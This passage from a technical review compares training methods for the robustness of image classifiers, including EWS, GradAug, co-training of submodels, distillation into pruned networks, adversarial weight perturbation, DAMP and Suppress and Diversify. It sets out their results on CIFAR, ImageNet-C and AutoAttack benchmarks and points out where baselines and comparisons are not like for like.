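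The FGSM results are weak evidence of adversarial robustness, because FGSM takes a single step and often misses adversarial images that a longer search would find. The ordinary ResNet-50 here had an accuracy of 27.9% under FGSM, while the one tested by Guo and colleagues had 3.9% under PGD, although the bounds may differ. CutMix, which trains no subnetworks, also did slightly better than GradAug. Without results for PGD or AutoAttack, it is unclear whether GradAug makes networks more robust or only harder to attack in one step.

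### What distillation and extra computation contribute

Yang, Zhu and Chen also separated the effect of the subnetworks from that of the resized images. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and measured its accuracy on clean images:

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.53 |
| Random subnetworks, original images | 81.74 |
| Full network, resized images | 82.27 |
| Random subnetworks, resized images | 83.98 |

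Training subnetworks on the original images gains only 0.21 points, whereas Guo and colleagues gained 0.83 points on CIFAR-10 by training random subnetworks on the same images as the full network. Width may explain the difference. The subnetworks in this experiment have at least 80% of the channels, and Guo and colleagues suspected that very wide subnetworks already match the full network too closely to learn much from it. Resizing the images gives wide subnetworks more to learn.

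Distillation accounts for about half of GradAug's gain in clean accuracy. Training the subnetworks on true labels instead of the full network's outputs lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 83.8% to 82.5%, compared with 81.5% for ordinary training. The EWS network also had lower error on corrupted images with distillation than with labels.

Subnetworks can also learn from each other instead of from the full network. *Co-training $2^L$ Submodels for Visual Recognition* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2022) trains two subnetworks with randomly dropped layers, giving equal weight to the label and the other subnetwork's output. The method blocks the gradient through whichever output is serving as the target, so each subnetwork moves towards the other's current output.

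Co-training raised the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-H, a large vision transformer with 32 blocks, from 84.9% to 85.5%. For a ResNet-50, the architecture in most of the EWS experiments, the gain was only 0.1 percentage points. Part of the benefit seems to come from sharing weights. When two separate networks taught each other under the same settings, the ViT-H reached only 83.1%, although better settings might have helped.

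Touvron and colleagues tested the ViT-H on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of ordinary photographs of the same classes, where its accuracy improved from 75.6% to 76.3%. That 0.7-point gain is almost the same as the gain on the original test photographs, so the network became more accurate without becoming noticeably less sensitive to the change of dataset. They did not test corrupted or adversarial images.

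They also removed one block at a time from a trained ViT-H, which gave 32 subnetworks. Most were about 83.55% accurate on ImageNet, close to the full network's 83.6%. The subnetworks' accuracy on ImageNet did not correlate strongly with their accuracy on ImageNet-V2. The range is so narrow that chance could hide a correlation, but the result doesn't support using a subnetwork's ImageNet accuracy to predict its accuracy on different images.

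GradAug takes more computation than ordinary training, at 61 minutes per epoch compared with 22, but longer ordinary training alone would probably not have matched it on clean images. When Yang, Zhu and Chen tested ordinary training, accuracy was 76.5% after 90 epochs and 76.4% after 200.

The evidence from co-training is less favourable. Touvron and colleagues estimate that co-training doubles the computation per epoch. Their ViT-H reached 85.0% after 400 epochs of co-training and 84.9% after 800 epochs of ordinary training, so the advantage nearly disappears with equal computation. Going from 400 to 800 epochs raised accuracy to 85.5% with co-training, but added only 0.1 points with ordinary training. A fair test of EWS would need to repeat the comparison on corrupted images, which neither study does.

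### Distilling into a subnetwork that replaces the full one

Distillation can also make a subnetwork robust enough to use in place of the full network. Jian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks without Adversarial Examples*, start with a dense network that someone else has trained adversarially. They copy it, gradually prune the copy's weights, and train the copy to match the original's outputs on clean images. The original network stays fixed.

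They also add a penalty that discourages each layer from retaining information about the input image that is unrelated to the label. The next table shows results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, whose dense version has a robust accuracy of 52.61% under AutoAttack.

| Training of the pruned copy | 75% sparsity (%) | 87.5% sparsity (%) | 93.75% sparsity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
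| Distillation | 48.26 | 44.87 | 42.01 |
| Distillation and penalty | 49.03 | 46.09 | 43.33 |
| Distillation and penalty, 20% attacked images | 51.07 | 50.07 | 48.44 |

A copy that starts with the robust network's weights loses all its robustness when trained on labels and clean images. Distillation on the same images preserves most of it. When attacked images replace a fifth of the clean ones, a network with a sixteenth of the weights loses only 4.2 points.

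An experiment on CIFAR-100 shows how strongly labels and the teacher's outputs can pull in different directions. Jian and colleagues pruned a network to 75% sparsity and added a label term with different weights:

| Weight of the label term | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.92 | 26.44 |
| 0.01 | 61.74 | 25.31 |
| 0.1 | 65.03 | 22.52 |
| 1 | 78.66 | 0.08 |

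Training on clean-image labels favours features that work on clean images, including those an attacker can exploit. The robust teacher's outputs come from a network that has learned to avoid such features, so the two training signals conflict. This conflict is specific to clean-image labels. In the adversarial version of EWS, the full network learns from labels on attacked images, so its label term supports robustness.

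Matching the teacher's outputs on clean images preserved most of its robust accuracy. This suggests that the pruned copy also agreed with the teacher on many attacked images, which matching on clean images doesn't guarantee. The copy's inherited weights probably helped. Jian and colleagues also trained small dense networks adversarially from scratch, and at the smallest size the pruned copy's accuracy under AutoAttack was 10.47 points higher.

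But these experiments don't test whether a stronger subnetwork makes its full network more robust. The dense teacher's weights never change, so its robust accuracy stays at 52.61% however well the pruned copy learns. In EWS, the subnetwork and the full network share weights. A direct test would copy the trained weights back into the dense network, restore the weights that pruning removed, and run AutoAttack on the result. The restored weights might no longer work well with the retrained ones.

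### Training with changed weights

Since a mask is one way of changing a network's weights, a natural alternative to EWS is to train with other changes. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), introduced in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), looks for a small harmful change ν to the weights as well as a harmful change δ to the image:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta}L(x+\delta;\,\theta+\nu)\right]$$

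AWP trains the whole network on the labels, without a subnetwork or teacher, and computes the gradient of its loss at the changed weights. AWP alone beat EWS alone in all six direct comparisons by Guo and colleagues, so distilling into subnetworks is not the most effective known way to use weight changes in adversarial training.

AWP may work for reasons that have little to do with tolerance of missing parts. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes most of AWP's benefit to less overfitting, which agrees with the small advantage that Stutz and colleagues found once they stopped training early. It also reports that small perturbations improve the best robust accuracy reached during training, while large ones reduce it significantly. It proposes that a network has limited capacity, so it has to give up some resistance to attacks to withstand large weight changes.

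Masks of width 0.7 are very large weight changes, yet EWS improved robust accuracy in all 15 comparisons. This may be because EWS computes the classification loss for the unmasked full network and uses the mask only in the distillation term, whereas AWP computes the classification loss at the changed weights. EWS therefore still trains the full network directly to classify attacked images well.

For corrupted images, the most relevant alternative is DAMP, which multiplies weights by random factors during training. This can resemble training on varied inputs, because changing a weight can have the same effect as changing an input. For example, a unit that multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2 gets 6. If a corruption raises the input by 10%, the result is 6.6, the same as if the weight had been raised by 10%.

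The match is imperfect in a convolutional network because each filter weight applies at every position in the image. Changing a weight therefore has the same relative effect everywhere, while noise affects each pixel differently.

*Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (2024) compares DAMP with a version that adds random numbers to the weights instead of multiplying them. The additive version improved corruption robustness only slightly over ordinary training, and DAMP improved it more. DAMP also had the best average corruption robustness of the methods in the paper's benchmark tests. The kind of weight change a network learns to tolerate therefore seems to matter, and general flatness of the loss may not be enough.

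A mask is also a multiplicative change, with factors of 0 and 1. Training subnetworks may help on corrupted images because removing a channel has the same effect on the next layer as an input that sets the channel's output to zero. But Dropout also multiplies by zero, and it left the mCE unchanged in the ImageNet tests by Guo and colleagues. Factors closer to 1 may resemble real corruptions better than removing a channel does.

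### Keeping stable channels instead of repairing weak subnetworks

EWS looks for weak parts of a network and tries to improve them. *Suppress and Diversify* (S&D) finds the channels that corruption affects least, discards the others and makes varied copies of the stable ones. Yang and colleagues apply it to the stem, as in their isolation experiment with stable and sensitive channels. It works as follows:

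1. In each of five early epochs, compare the stem's outputs for clean and corrupted versions of the same images. The more similar they are, the higher the score.
2. Store the set of filters with the best score so far. The score includes a bonus that grows over the five rounds, because filters usually become better at distinguishing classes as training continues.
3. After the last round, keep the more stable half of the stored filters.
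4. Fill the empty places with altered copies. To make one, shuffle a filter's input channels, then either flip the filter horizontally or vertically or swap its rows and columns.
5. Put all the filters back into the network and continue ordinary training.

A ResNet-50 has 64 filters in its stem, so 32 are originals and 32 are altered copies. The method uses no teacher, and no subnetwork needs its own training pass. Each scoring round takes about 0.3 seconds, compared with 2,294 seconds for a full epoch.

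Yang and colleagues compare S&D with several other methods by plain accuracy on ImageNet-C. Stochastic depth, which drops whole blocks at random during training, is a useful baseline because it trains random subnetworks without distillation.

| Method | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Difference from ordinary training | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2 | | Baseline |
| Dynamic sparse training | 38.7 | −0.5 | Original paper |
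| Stochastic depth | 38.9 | −0.3 | New run |
| EWS | 40.6 | +1.4 | Original paper |
| DAMP | 41.4 | +2.2 | Original paper |
| S&D | 42.7 | +3.5 | New run |

S&D is 2.1 points ahead of EWS, but Yang and colleagues took the results for EWS, dynamic sparse training and DAMP from the original publications and compared them with their own baseline, which can distort the differences. For example, dynamic sparse training appears worse than dense training here, although its own paper reports that it can be better.

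The figure for EWS is also hard to trace. Guo and colleagues reported that mCE fell from 76.5% to 75.1%, which is also an improvement of 1.4 points. Adding those points to the baseline accuracy of 39.2% would be wrong, because mCE and accuracy have different units. At the conversion rate of about 0.8, an mCE of 75.1% corresponds to an accuracy of about 40.5%, so the final result of 40.6% is roughly right. But their baseline would have an accuracy of about 39.4%, and EWS would improve it by about 1.1 points rather than 1.4.

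When both methods use AugMix, their order changes, and EWS finishes slightly ahead with an mCE of 67.5%, against 68.1% for S&D. S&D improves on its baseline of 72.8% by 4.7 points and EWS by only 0.9, but EWS finishes ahead because the AugMix baseline of Guo and colleagues was already 4.4 points better. They trained for 180 epochs on ImageNet and Yang and colleagues for 90, which may explain the difference between the baselines. A stronger baseline might leave S&D less to improve, so neither the final scores nor the improvements show which method is better.

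S&D also makes a ResNet-50 less accurate on clean images. The table below adds ImageNet-C̄ (a set of ten other corruptions) and TrivialAugment (which applies one randomly chosen operation to each training image).

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE, ImageNet-C (%) | mCE, ImageNet-C̄ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7 → 74.5 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2 → 74.9 | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 |
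| TrivialAugment | 76.7 → 75.3 | 70.3 → 67.7 | 75.5 → 75.7 |
| Mixup | 76.7 → 74.9 | 71.7 → 68.1 | 71.4 → 71.1 |

With standard augmentation, S&D raises accuracy on corrupted images by 3.5 points and lowers accuracy on clean images by 1.2, so the robustness gap shrinks by 4.7 points. GradAug has nearly the opposite effect, greatly improving clean accuracy and probably widening the gap. Yang and colleagues can recover most of the lost clean accuracy by using an ordinary network for images that seem clean and an S&D network for the rest, but this requires storing both.

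The improvement is much smaller on ImageNet-C̄, where it is 1.2 points with standard augmentation and close to zero or negative with the other three. S&D uses corrupted images to choose its filters, so they may be stable mainly under similar corruptions. Yang and colleagues report consistent gains with different choices of transformation, but the ImageNet-C̄ results suggest that the benefit doesn't extend equally to all corruptions. EWS with standard augmentation searches without corrupted images, which is another reason to be careful when comparing the two methods.

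The gains on transformers are also small. On a version of ImageNet-C with 100 classes, S&D lowered the mCE of a small vision transformer from 76.2% to 76.1% and that of MobileViT from 88.8% to 87.3%, but raised that of EfficientFormer, another compact transformer, from 73.7% to 74.4%. Averaged over four sets of corrupted images, all three models improved, but by at most one point.

Some of S&D's advantage may come from how it affects batch normalization. Yang and colleagues tested several methods that adapt a network to corrupted images while it is running, including one that only updates the stored means and variances. At the highest severity on ImageNet-C, accuracy with these updates was 31.5% without S&D and 31.9% with it. This 0.4-point difference is much smaller than S&D's 3.5-point advantage without adaptation, although the 3.5-point figure is an average over all five severities.

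Correcting the channel statistics removed most of S&D's benefit here, as we would expect if S&D mainly makes those statistics shift less under corruption. But S&D still added 0.5 to 3.2 points with each of seven more elaborate adaptation methods, so tolerance of shifted statistics is probably only part of the explanation. Running the same test on networks trained with EWS would show whether EWS's gains on corrupted images also shrink once the statistics are corrected.
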